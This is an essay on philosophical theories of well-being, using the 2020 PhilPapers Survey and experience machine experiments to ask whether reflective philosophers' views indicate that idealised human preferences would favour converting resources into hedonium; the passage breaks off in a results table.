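# What philosophers think makes a life go well, and what this shows about idealised human preferences

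## Theories of well-being and the idea of reflective convergence

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good in itself for the person whose life it is. They have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists in. Some hold that only pleasure makes a life go well, others that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, and others that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Each view has had able defenders who knew the objections to it. This raises the question of whether people who think long and well about the matter tend to reach the same view, and whether everyone else would reach it too, given the same time and information.

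### What well-being is

The words "in itself" exclude things that are good for people only because of what they lead to. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, sets aside money, medicine and sleep for this reason. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, suggests testing whether something is good in itself by imagining that someone gets it without its usual effects. If a lottery winner immediately loses all her winnings in a foolish investment, the win did her no good, so winning the lottery is not good in itself.

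"Good for the person" is also narrower than "good". Heathwood describes Korva, a student who loves meat but has come to believe, correctly in the example, that buying it from factory farms is seriously wrong. If she gives it up, her meals disappoint her, she sees less of her friends, and her health suffers. If she carries on, she seldom thinks about the question and feels good about herself. The vegetarian life is morally better but worse for Korva. Excellence is also distinct from well-being, since people often give up much of their own welfare to master something difficult.

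The value of a world is a separate matter from the well-being of anyone in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a world that contains only a stunning Vermeer, which might have some value although it holds nobody for whom anything is good. In 1903, G. E. Moore denied that "good for me" has any meaning of its own. He argued that either my pleasure is good or my having it is good, and there is nothing more to add. Most writers on well-being reject this and distinguish what is good for someone from what is good. Someone who accepts the distinction can think that pleasure is the only thing good for people and also that beauty or justice in itself makes a world better. Welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value, rules out that combination. An argument from a theory of well-being to a claim about what the universe should contain therefore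 needs welfarism or something close to it.

### Parfit's three theories

The usual classification of theories of well-being comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit divided the theories into hedonism, desire theory (he wrote "desire-fulfilment") and objective list theory, and declined to choose among them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls the scheme "now-standard" and lists leading authors who used it in works published between 1986 and 2015, before arguing for a more expansive one.

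Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain or displeasure is bad. Hooker describes well-being on this theory as pleasures minus pains, where a pleasure is an experience that someone finds attractive solely because of how it feels. The classical utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. The theory's main attraction is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it.

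It is harder to say what pleasure is. Parfit could find no quality common to quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy. He suggested that what they share is that the person wants the experience while she has it, and he called this view preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. Preference-hedonism has the odd implication that the torment was the better state for him. So two people who call themselves hedonists may disagree about which mental states to produce.

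The standard objection to hedonism is that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The usual example is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. An older objection concerns the quality of pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with a soul choosing, before birth, between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, with faint pleasures and no fixed end. If only intensity and duration count, some length of oyster life must be better. Some hedonists accept this conclusion, but John Stuart Mill rejected it. He claimed that some kinds of pleasure are by nature more valuable than others, as the choices of "competent judges" who have known both kinds would show. Critics reply that if the nobility of a pleasure adds to its value, then something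 besides pleasantness matters. Experientialism is the wider view that only a person's experiences affect how well her life goes, but that experiences can be valuable for reasons other than their pleasantness.

According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she knows that she has it. Hooker gives the main argument for preferring it to hedonism, which is that many people want more for themselves than pleasure and freedom from pain, such as knowing the truth even when ignorance would be more pleasant. The theory has needed several revisions, most of which Parfit worked through.

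Suppose you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he recovers without your knowing. If every desire counts, his recovery improved your life, which is hard to believe. Parfit therefore considers the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. But simply adding up these desires also gives implausible results. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and then supplies you for life. Because this strong desire is fulfilled every day, a simple sum implies that the addiction has greatly improved your life. Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some substantial part of it. This avoids the problem because few people would globally prefer to be addicts.

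Global preferences can still rest on ignorance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an orphan raised to be a monk chooses to remain one because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. This problem motivates informed-desire theory, on which the best life is the one a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. These have to be non-evaluative facts, about what would happen and what it would be like. If they included facts about what is good for her, the theory would be circular.

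The standard objection still applies. John Rawls imagined a man who clearly sees every option and wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man has a talent for useful mathematics, which he would be neglecting. He then imagines someone whose informed preference is to cause as much undetected pain as he can. Desire theorists may answer that real people with full information would not want such things. Parfit thinks this answer is inadequate, because anyone who concedes that the imagined lives would be bad for these people has already given up the theory. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had abandoned a similar view for a related reason and replaced it with what a person would want if his desires were in harmony with reason. This is a different test from being well informed, and it assumes that there are things people have reason to want.

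Objective list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and pleasure, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Parfit's sample list also includes moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. Hooker defends a shorter list (pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy) and argues that neither the appreciation of beauty nor a morally good life belongs on it. To test a candidate good, he imagines two lives as alike as possible except that one has more of that good, asks which is better for the person living it, and then checks whether a difference in some other good could explain the answer. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, supports the theory with Guy Fletcher's observation that people who say what they ultimately want for those they love typically produce a list,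 without supposing that everything on it reduces to one value.

Critics complain that the lists look arbitrary, and that a person may not care about a good that supposedly benefits him. Heathwood supports the second objection with the example of Ira, a happy autistic man who dutifully kept up friendships through his twenties, got no pleasure or practical help from them, and wondered after letting them go why he had waited so long. Heathwood concludes that the friendships did Ira no good. From this and similar cases he infers what philosophers call the resonance constraint, which says, roughly, that something benefits a person directly only if she has a positive attitude toward it or it involves her having a positive attitude.

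Reichlin answers both complaints with an account of desirability. An item belongs on the list if most people want it most of the time, most who get it enjoy it even when they had not wanted it before, the satisfaction lasts, people can come to appreciate a benefit they had overlooked, and they badly miss it once it has gone. He holds that wanting a thing is evidence of its value but does not create that value. He mentions shy people who had no wish for friends until somebody talked them into trying. This is a fair reply to those who have never tried, but a weaker one about Ira, who had years of experience to judge from.

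### One life under the different theories

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely to his face. The man never finds out and is content.

A hedonist has to say that the friends' contempt does not reduce this man's well-being, since his life feels exactly as it would if they were sincere. The betrayal could have harmed him by causing pain later, but in this example it does not. Preference-hedonism gives the same result, because it counts only preferences about what a person can detect in his own mind.

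According to desire theories, the answer depends on what the man wants. He almost certainly wants real friends who don't deceive him, so his life is going worse than he thinks, even if he never finds out. If he didn't care what they thought as long as the evenings were pleasant, these theories imply that the deception doesn't make his life worse.

An objective list theorist thinks the deceived man is worse off either way, because he lacks friendship and is badly wrong about something important in his own life. His pleasure still adds to his well-being if pleasure is on the list. Nagel writes that the natural view is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that hedonism gets this the wrong way round. A hedonist can reply that people who value loyalty for its own sake get more pleasure in the long run, so we would find Nagel's view appealing even if it were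 false.

Some theories do not fit neatly under the three headings. Parfit ended his appendix with a hybrid theory, on which what is good for a person is having knowledge, love or worthwhile activity while strongly wanting just these things. Either half alone may have little or no value. On this theory the betrayed man does very badly in this part of his life, because he has the enjoyment without the friendship. The theory also implies that Ira's friendships are worthless, as Heathwood wanted. Hooker rejects hybrids, arguing that innocent pleasure from a trivial or mistaken source is still a benefit.

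Perfectionism, which goes back to Aristotle, is usually a kind of objective list theory in which the goods on the list are good because they perfect human nature. Any theory of well-being faces two questions, which things are good for people and what makes them good, and perfectionism is an answer to the second. A philosopher who thinks that only pleasure is good for us, because it fulfils our nature, agrees with hedonists about which things are good for people but disagrees about what makes them good.

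Life-satisfaction theories identify well-being with a person's overall judgement of how her life is going. L. W. Sumner and others have treated this as a fourth option that Parfit left out. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that it is a version of the global desire theory, and an implausible one, because it implies that people can change how well their lives are going at any moment and for any reason, and that small children and some animals have no well-being. Nagel's man makes this classification look debatable, because he judges that his life is going well even though it lacks the real affection he wants from his life as a whole.

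### Idealised preferences, convergence and hedonium

Idealised (or "extrapolated") preferences are what people would want if they were better informed, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Informed-desire theorists correct a person's desires in a similar way to find out what is good for her. But idealised preferences can concern anything, including strangers, animals and the distant future, and a person might have one whose fulfilment would do nothing for her own well-being. Ideal-adviser theories in ethics depend on some version of this notion, as does coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what a powerful AI should aim at. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, because nobody has finished the process that defines them.

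Reflective convergence is the movement of people who start from different views towards one view as they reflect longer and better. Neither agreement alone nor one person's change of mind establishes it, since people with the same teachers may agree without reflection having moved any of them. It would be better evidence if people from several starting points mostly moved towards the same view, and if those who had thought hardest did so more often. Mill assumed a convergence of this sort about pleasures when he appealed to competent judges. The grass-counter is a reason not to take it for granted, because he has all the facts and still ends up with a preference that others don't share. Parfit found it striking how fundamentally those who had addressed the question of well-being disagreed. Many were convinced hedonists, and many others were just as convinced that hedonism was a gross mistake.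 But he was describing opinion at one time, and philosophers who are divided at one time may still be moving towards agreement.

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the resources used. In an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman and distinguishes it from "utilitronium", which can mean matter optimised for whatever one considers valuable, including preference satisfaction. In *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal. It fills the universe with euphoric digital minds and, to save resources, leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. Such a universe would contain no friendship, no real knowledge, and perhaps nobody who wanted anything except for the pleasure to continue. According to a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, some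 people think this outcome is good, while others treat its undesirability as an argument that not all value reduces to happiness.

Nagel describes a similar case, in which an intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune for him. Nagel thinks the misfortune lies in what the adult has lost, and he does not consider a contented infant unfortunate. By the same reasoning, turning existing people into hedonium would be a catastrophe for them, but a blissful mind made from scratch would have lost nothing. Whether making such a mind would be a good use of the matter it is made from is a separate question.

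### Philosophers as a sample

If we can't observe idealised preferences, we can study people whose preferences have come closer to them. Philosophers who work on well-being are an obvious choice. They know the main arguments and the best replies, they have spent years comparing cases like those of Ira and the addict, and colleagues have criticised their conclusions in print. They also publish their views and answer surveys. Philosophers have had more practice than most people at the kind of reflection that theories of well-being depend on. Heathwood describes the field's method as testing general claims against intuitions about carefully specified cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, every theory of well-being ultimately rests on reflective judgement.

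Professional training, however, improves philosophers' reasoning and supplies them with arguments much more than it gives them the relevant experience. Mill held that a competent judge must have experienced both of the things she compares, and reading about pleasure does not acquaint anyone with the pleasures that hedonium would contain.

The inference from philosophers' opinions to humanity's idealised preferences needs three premises:

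1. The reflection that philosophers do resembles the process that would turn people's present preferences into idealised ones.
2. Philosophers' views about well-being have settled, or are settling.
3. What they settle on bears on whether to make hedonium.

If all three hold, the view philosophers settle on is evidence about whether idealised human preferences would endorse turning resources into pure pleasure. A shift among philosophers towards hedonism would be some evidence for such an endorsement, and a shift towards objective list theories would be some evidence against it.

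The premises can also fail separately. Philosophers might reflect in the right way but still settle into stable camps, which would leave no single view to extrapolate. Or they might all come to agree because of whom departments hire, which would satisfy the premise about settling but undermine the one about resemblance.

A theory of well-being does not by itself determine whether someone should support filling the universe with euphoric minds, or hedonium. Hedonists about well-being can oppose it if they think that beauty or justice also makes a world better. Objective list theorists who count pleasure among the goods may have to support it if it would produce enough pleasure to outweigh everything else on their list.

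## What philosophers answered in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey

The broadest evidence on which theory of well-being philosophers hold probably comes from one multiple-choice question in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. The paper, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the online philosophy index PhilPapers, summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About half of those who answered the well-being question chose objective list theory, with desire theory second and hedonism third.

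The survey result is most relevant to the premise that philosophers' views have settled or are settling. It shows how opinion was divided in autumn 2020 but not which way it was moving, because the first survey, in 2009, had no question on well-being.

### Who answered the question

The editors invited 7,685 people to take the survey. Of these, 6,112 were regular faculty in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published philosophy in English. The editors emailed everyone in mid-October, sent two reminders, and closed the survey a month later. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it, and another 487 consented but did not finish.

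These respondents are a narrower group than the word "philosophers" suggests. About 56% worked in the United States. About 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, and men outnumbered women by almost four to one. The editors asked nothing drawn from non-Western or non-analytic traditions because they could not find questions familiar to enough respondents and suited to a multiple-choice format.

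Everyone answered forty main questions. The well-being question was one of sixty additional ones. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the editors assigned each of these to a randomly selected sixth of the participants. Each person therefore had to answer at least fifty questions and could also answer any or all of the other fifty. The well-being question was "Well-being: hedonism/experientialism, desire satisfaction, or objective list?"

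A sixth of the 1,785 respondents is about 300, but 1,151 people saw the question, so roughly three quarters of those who saw it had volunteered for extra questions. The question got 967 answers, because 184 of the 1,151 skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue.

Respondents could accept a theory or lean toward it, and the published percentages combine the two, so a firm supporter of the objective list theory counts the same as someone who slightly prefers it to the alternatives. Respondents could also judge each theory separately, endorse more than one, write in a different view, or answer that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter.

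### The answers

| Answer | Endorsed, alone or with another | Endorsed alone | Share of those who endorsed exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 514 (53.2%) | 483 (49.9%) | 66% |
| Desire satisfaction | 180 (18.6%) | 146 (15.1%) | 20% |
| Hedonism/experientialism | 123 (12.7%) | 98 (10.1%) | 13% |
| Other | 194 (20.1%) | | |

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* has the same percentages for the three theories but lists "other" at 24.8%. Of the 967 respondents, 727 endorsed exactly one theory. The remaining 240 make up 24.8%, so the website's "other" covers everyone who did not endorse exactly one theory. About 45 of these 240 endorsed two or more. The editors' published tables include those people under each theory they endorsed, which leaves 194 people, or 20.1%, under "other". This smaller group includes people who were undecided, found the question too unclear or wrote in their own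 theory.

The final column excludes all 240 of these answers, a quarter of the total, and gives shares of the remaining 727. These are the most favourable figures for the objective list. It seems fairer to say that about half of the philosophers who answered favoured the objective list and a fifth favoured none of the three options.

### How far the figures can be trusted

If the 967 were a random sample from a much larger population, the standard error of the 53.2% for the objective list would be √(0.532 × 0.468/967), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 50% to 56%. For the share who endorsed only the list, the interval is about 47% to 53%. It is therefore unclear whether the list has a majority in that population, but sampling error cannot explain its lead of more than thirty points over desire theory. The gap between desire theory and hedonism is also hard to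 attribute to chance. Of the 244 people who endorsed just one of these two, 146 chose desire theory, about three standard errors above an even split.

However, the 967 respondents were not a random sample. The editors tried to correct for two ways in which they might be unrepresentative.

People who volunteered to answer more questions were more often men, analytic philosophers, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of knowledge). To remove this "enthusiast bias", the editors looked only at the random sixth of respondents who had to answer each question. This made little difference to the results on well-being. Among everyone who saw the question, 44.7% endorsed the objective list, 15.6% desire satisfaction and 10.7% hedonism or experientialism. In the random sixth, the figures were 44.1%, 17.9% and 11.0%. Because this sample is smaller, the 44.1% figure has a margin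 of error of between five and six points.

The respondents also weren't representative of the people invited. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was 1.5 times as large among respondents as among those invited, while women and historians of philosophy took part at roughly three quarters of the expected rate. The editors reweighted the random sixth to match the invited population in gender and specialism, which gave corrected figures of 43.4% for the objective list, 16.2% for desire satisfaction and 11.1% for hedonism or experientialism.

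The corrected 43.4% and the uncorrected 53.2% cannot be compared directly, because only the corrected figures count people who skipped the question or did not know the issue. These people made up about 16% of everyone who saw the question. If their share was the same in the corrected sample, removing them gives about 52%, 19% and 13%, close to the uncorrected figures.

Reweighting by gender and specialism cannot show how the views of people who took part differ from those of otherwise similar people who did not, and the editors think further biases are likely. Even a small bias could remove the objective list's majority. Assuming the percentages are right for the 23% who completed the survey, the majority in the whole population would disappear if only 49% of everyone else favoured the objective list. Its position as the most popular of the three theories is fairly secure. To erase its lead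 over desire theory, desire theorists would have to outnumber list theorists by about ten points among the people who did not take part, when they trail by more than thirty among those who did.

### Specialists, and the views that accompany the list

Most of the 967 respondents do not work on well-being. A philosopher of physics who answers this as one of fifty or a hundred questions is not drawing on years of thought about cases like those of Ira and the grass-counter, so specialists' answers are better evidence of where long reflection leads.

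Excluding "other" answers, 19.8% of specialists in value theory endorsed desire satisfaction, compared with 27.2% of non-specialists. The editors list no statistically significant difference for hedonism or the objective list, so it is unclear which of the two the specialists preferred instead.

It would be a mistake to make much of this difference. "Value theory" is one of PhilPapers' broad topic clusters, and the survey did not list well-being as a specialism. About 23% of all respondents who chose at least one theory endorsed desire satisfaction. For the two groups to average out at that figure, roughly half of these respondents must have been value theorists, far more than can have studied theories of well-being in detail. With groups of that size, a gap of 7.4 points is about two and a half standard errors. The editors ran the same comparison on more than two hundred answer options,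 so some gaps this large would occur by chance. They also caution that people may choose a specialism because of views they already hold.

A respondent's beliefs about value in general are a better guide to her answer on well-being. The editors scored each respondent on each answer, from −2 for rejecting it to 2 for accepting it, and calculated the correlations between these scores. Accepting the objective list theory correlated with thinking that the meaning of life is objective (0.46) and that aesthetic value is objective (0.38). It correlated negatively (−0.40) with a Humean view of practical reason, on which what a person has reason to do ultimately depends on what she wants.

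Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. Views on the meaning of life can account for 21% of the variation in views on well-being, views on aesthetic value for 14%, and views on practical reason for 16%. These shares are substantial for a survey of opinions, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

The pattern makes sense, because a philosopher who thinks that a painting can be beautiful whether or not anyone likes it will find it easy to accept that friendship can be good for someone whether or not he wants it. A Humean will ask what could make friendship good for a man who does not care about it. The correlations don't show which belief came first. Some respondents may have started with a general belief in objective value and applied it to well-being, and others may have been persuaded by examples such as Nagel's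 betrayed man and generalised from there. If many did the first, much of the support for the objective list theory depends on whether the belief in objective value would survive further reflection.

Belief in objective value counts against desire theory, but it does not by itself favour objective list theory over hedonism. A hedonist can say that pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it, which is as objective a claim as any about knowledge or friendship. Someone convinced that value is objective would still have to decide whether pleasure is the only thing that has it, and the correlations don't help with that question.

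Other associations are weaker. Specialists in the philosophy of religion were somewhat more likely to endorse the objective list (a correlation of 0.17) and less likely to endorse desire satisfaction (−0.15). Respondents working in the United States were slightly less inclined to hedonism or experientialism (−0.14), and British nationals were slightly less inclined to desire satisfaction (−0.15). These correlations are probably real, since the published list includes only those that would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times, but each accounts for only 2% or 3% of the variation. Nationality and place of work have no obvious bearing on which theory is true, so it is mildly reassuring that they make so little difference.

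There are no earlier figures for well-being, so the survey's best sign of changing opinion would be a difference between younger and older philosophers. The largest correlation with year of birth that the editors report is for veganism, which younger respondents were more likely to favour (0.27). No theory of well-being appears among the strongest correlations they report, which is weak evidence that opinion on well-being was not shifting quickly between generations.

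### The wording of the first option

Before the survey opened, the editors widened the first option from "hedonism" to "hedonism/experientialism". The draft they had posted for discussion, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), listed the choices as hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective list.

The first option, "hedonism/experientialism", also covers experientialists who value some experiences for more than their pleasantness. An experientialist of this kind might think that the experience of understanding a proof is better for her than an equally pleasant hot bath. Hedonists would disagree, but both would choose this option. The published figures do not separate the two groups, so the 123 respondents who endorsed the option are an upper limit on the number who endorsed hedonism itself.

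The option groups hedonists with other experientialists, which suits the question of whether anything besides experience can be good for a person. All 123 respondents who chose it presumably agree that Nagel's betrayed man loses nothing as long as he never finds out. The option is less suitable for finding out which experiences they think worth producing, because a hedonist and an experientialist who prizes understanding could disagree sharply about that.

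The editors considered and dropped two questions that would have helped. One was whether there is any value outside consciousness, which would have identified respondents who think that only experience is good for people but that other things, such as beauty, also make a world better. The other was whether pleasure is a particular kind of feeling or has to be understood in terms of desire. Preference-hedonists, who take the latter view, could reasonably have chosen the first option, the second or both.

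Quite a few respondents seem to have seen such an overlap. About a fifth of those who endorsed hedonism or experientialism also endorsed another theory, as did about a fifth of those who endorsed desire satisfaction, but only 6% of those who endorsed an objective list did. A likely reason is that most lists already include pleasure, so a list theorist who values pleasure need not choose hedonism as well, while a hedonist who has begun to think that knowledge might matter a little has to choose a second theory or switch to a different one.

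### What "objective list" covers

The three options follow Parfit's standard classification. Other ways of dividing the field would have split the largest group of answers. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five main conceptions. It adds life satisfaction and separates eudaimonia, the broadly Aristotelian idea of living well as a human being, from other objective lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia instead treats Aristotelian accounts as one version of objective list theory. A respondent with an Aristotelian view who followed the encyclopedia would have chosen the third option, while one who agreed with Margolis and colleagues might have written in a different answer.

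Even without the Aristotelians, the third option covers many different views. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* warns that there are too many variants to speak of "the objective list theory". Parfit's sample list included moral goodness and the awareness of beauty, but Hooker's list excludes both. A religious philosopher might put closeness to God at the top. Philosophers with any of these views could have chosen "objective list", and their shared belief would have been that something besides experience is good for people, whether or not they want it.

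They could also disagree about how much each good matters. Suppose two philosophers list only pleasure and friendship, and compare two lives. The first life scores 10 for pleasure and 0 for friendship, and the second scores 6 for each. One philosopher gives pleasure nine tenths of the weight, so she rates the first life at 9 and the second at 6, and ranks them as a hedonist would. The other weights the two goods equally, rates the lives at 5 and 6, and prefers the second. Both are objective list theorists, and nothing in the survey would distinguish them. If the objective list majority were made up of people like the first philosopher, it would be much closer to hedonism in practice than the label suggests.

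Heathwood and Reichlin disagree about whether a good can benefit someone who is unmoved by it. List theorists can take either side, but those who agree with Heathwood must keep some item on the list that a person need not want. Anyone who goes further and requires both the good and the person's enthusiasm for it, as Parfit suggested in closing, holds a hybrid theory.

The survey offered no "hybrid" option, but 13 people wrote in "hybrid" or something like it, making it the most common alternative answer on well-being. Adding the 45 or so who endorsed more than one theory gives about 6% of the total. This is a poor estimate of how many philosophers hold hybrid theories, because some of the 45 may have been torn between two theories, and an unknown number of hybrid theorists may have chosen "objective list" as close enough. The editors warn that, on several questions, counting only the people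 who chose more than one option understates the popularity of combined views.

Respondents agreed much more that hedonism is false than on what should replace it. Of the 727 people who endorsed exactly one theory, 629 (87%) chose desire satisfaction or the objective list, both of which allow that things other than a person's own experiences can make her life better. The objection that the objective list option groups together different views does not affect this result, since nearly all of those views are incompatible with hedonism. A large majority of respondents also said that they would not enter the experience machine, which fits this result.

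A perfectionist who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, because it fulfils human nature, might have chosen the first option because of what she thinks is good, or the third because of her explanation of why it is good. There are probably too few such people to affect the totals.

### Objections to surveying philosophers

Many respondents complained to the editors, Bourget and Chalmers, about the answer options. In *Editors' thoughts*, the two accept one common complaint, that the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They had meant the write-in answers to make up for missing options. In the comments on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Begins*, an announcement on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Alastair Norcross reported answering one three-way question with "utilitarianism" because, he said, it supports elements of all three options depending on the facts. In that exchange,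 the editors said that the list was imperfect but that no good canonical set of options existed. This defence is not really needed for well-being, because Parfit's three theories are about the closest thing philosophy has to a canonical set.

The 2009 survey had drawn similar complaints, which PhilPapers groups into four types in a document on that survey's design. The most common complaints were about particular questions. The next two, about equally common, were that the survey was biased against non-analytic traditions and that its answer options were too brief. The least common among respondents was that a survey of philosophical opinion is unphilosophical or beside the point. But many people who had not taken part wrote in with this objection, and the editors inferred that it was widespread in the population as a whole. The philosophers most suspicious of choosing between named theories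 are therefore likely to be missing from the results, and reweighting by gender or specialism cannot correct for their absence.

An essay in the magazine The Point develops this objection. The essayist complains that the format presents philosophy as a set of clear questions with two or three possible answers each, when much of the best philosophy challenges the questions. Wittgenstein argued that disputes between rival "isms" tend to collapse when examined closely. Cora Diamond finds eating animals deeply troubling, but her main point is that the familiar arguments against it misunderstand what is at issue. Iris Murdoch and Martha Nussbaum treat ethics as more a matter of seeing a situation well than of choosing among fixed options. The essayist calls the survey's approach "snap-to-grid thinking" and doubts that adding different questions would help, since the objection is to asking questions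 of this kind at all.

The objection has some force for well-being. A philosopher might think that what is good for a dying patient, a small child and a monk differs so much that no single theory covers all three. If she answered that the question is too unclear, she would be counted among the 194 in the "other" row, along with people who were undecided. If long reflection tends to produce views like hers, the survey would show this only as a slightly larger "other" row. Still, three quarters of respondents accepted exactly one of Parfit's three labels, and only a fifth accepted none. The format loses detail, but it is hard to see how it could have produced such a large lead for one theory.

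The editors defend the survey mainly by making modest claims for it. They expect the results to interest future historians. They also say that philosophers constantly make claims about what most of their colleagues think, for instance when arguing that a view deserves to be taken seriously, and that it is better to base such claims on data. A third possible use is as a guide to which views are true, but this would require that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The editors say it is unclear whether it does, so they do not recommend using the results in this way. The essay in The Point quotes them on this possibility as though they were speculating in its favour.

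## Experiments on the experience machine and on everyday judgments of well-being

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of one imagined case, Robert Nozick's experience machine. In the 2020 survey, more than three quarters of respondents said they would not enter it. Since about 2010, experimenters have presented altered versions of the case to students and members of the public, and the share choosing the machine has ranged from a tenth to almost nine tenths, depending on the version. Other researchers have described whole lives to people without philosophical training and asked how well those lives are going. These participants gave happiness more weight than philosophers' preference for objective lists would suggest.

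### Nozick's argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While you are inside, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In his 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life and do not remember having done so.

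Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he doubted that someone who has spent years in a tank has any character traits, such as bravery, kindness or wit. He also objected that the machine confines us to a world that people have made. He then imagined one machine that would turn us into whatever sort of person we wished to be, and another that would produce whatever results in the world we would have produced ourselves. He found these disturbing as well, because they would live our lives for us.

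As an argument against hedonism, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine would give a person better experiences than the life she would otherwise lead.
2. If only experiences affect well-being, she would therefore be better off in the machine.
3. Most people who consider the case would not enter.
4. They refuse because they care, for their own sake, about something besides their experiences.
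5. The best explanation of why so many people care about it is that it really is good for them.
6. So something besides experience affects well-being, and hedonism and experientialism are both false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains why the fifth step has to be an inference to the best explanation. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. Similarly, most people value contact with reality, but this does not entail that it is valuable. A hedonist can therefore resist the argument by finding a better explanation of why people refuse to plug into the machine.

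*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) lists 28 authors who stated or implied that the experience machine thought experiment refutes hedonism, or all theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

Philosophers have usually assumed that the experience machine is no objection to desire theory, since most people want to live in reality and would not get what they want in the machine. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions this assumption. One difficulty is that some people do want to plug in, and desire theory implies that they would be better off if they did. Nozick himself was not defending desire theory. He wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important, which is an objective list theorist's claim.

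### Why "would you enter?" is the wrong question

In the PhilPapers survey, 1,642 philosophers answered the experience machine question. Of these, 76.9% would not enter or leaned that way, 13.3% would, and 9.8% gave another answer. When the other answers are excluded, 12.9% of specialists in value theory would enter, compared with 16.4% of everyone else. Those percentages imply groups of roughly 680 and 800 people, so the gap is just under two standard errors and may be due to chance.

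The share who would enter the experience machine (13.3%) is close to the share who endorsed hedonism or experientialism (12.7%), but there are good reasons why these might not be the same people.

The survey question was "would you enter?", but hedonism is a theory about what would be better for you. A hedonist with small children might think the machine would be by far the best thing for her but still refuse for their sake. Some of the philosophers in an experiment by Guido Löhr gave reasons of this kind, such as being unable to ignore a husband and son. A committed hedonistic utilitarian should probably refuse as well because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she could do more for total happiness by staying outside and persuading two other people to plug in.

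The answers can also mislead in the other direction. Someone in constant pain might enter the machine even if she thinks reality is good for her in itself, because she thinks relief matters more. Nozick tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that the alternative is not a dreadful life. He wanted to know whether a life in the machine would be the best possible life, or tie for best. The survey's short question doesn't state these conditions, so respondents have to supply them, though most philosophers will have met them before.

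Familiarity with the thought experiment may itself affect people's answers. Nozick asked readers who said they would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, before they reminded themselves that only experiences could matter. People who decline may also be answering from theory, because many of them learned from textbooks that declining is the right answer.

### Versions of the case

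In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside an experience machine, and that they could now leave it. He told some of them that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should want to leave when they learn they are already in one.

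Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the experience machine scenario, including Nozick's own. In another version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and to say what would be best for Boris himself. Because Boris is a stranger, the students' own attachments should matter less, and because he has lived both ways, neither option is the status quo.

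Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, again used a scenario about the reader's own life but asked what would be "the best thing for you to do for yourself". In a second version, all the reader's family and friends have already accepted machines of their own, so she will lose contact with them whether or not she accepts one.

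Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the Boris story so that he would be equally happy in either life.

| Version | Respondents | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's case (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, reality is prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 87% |
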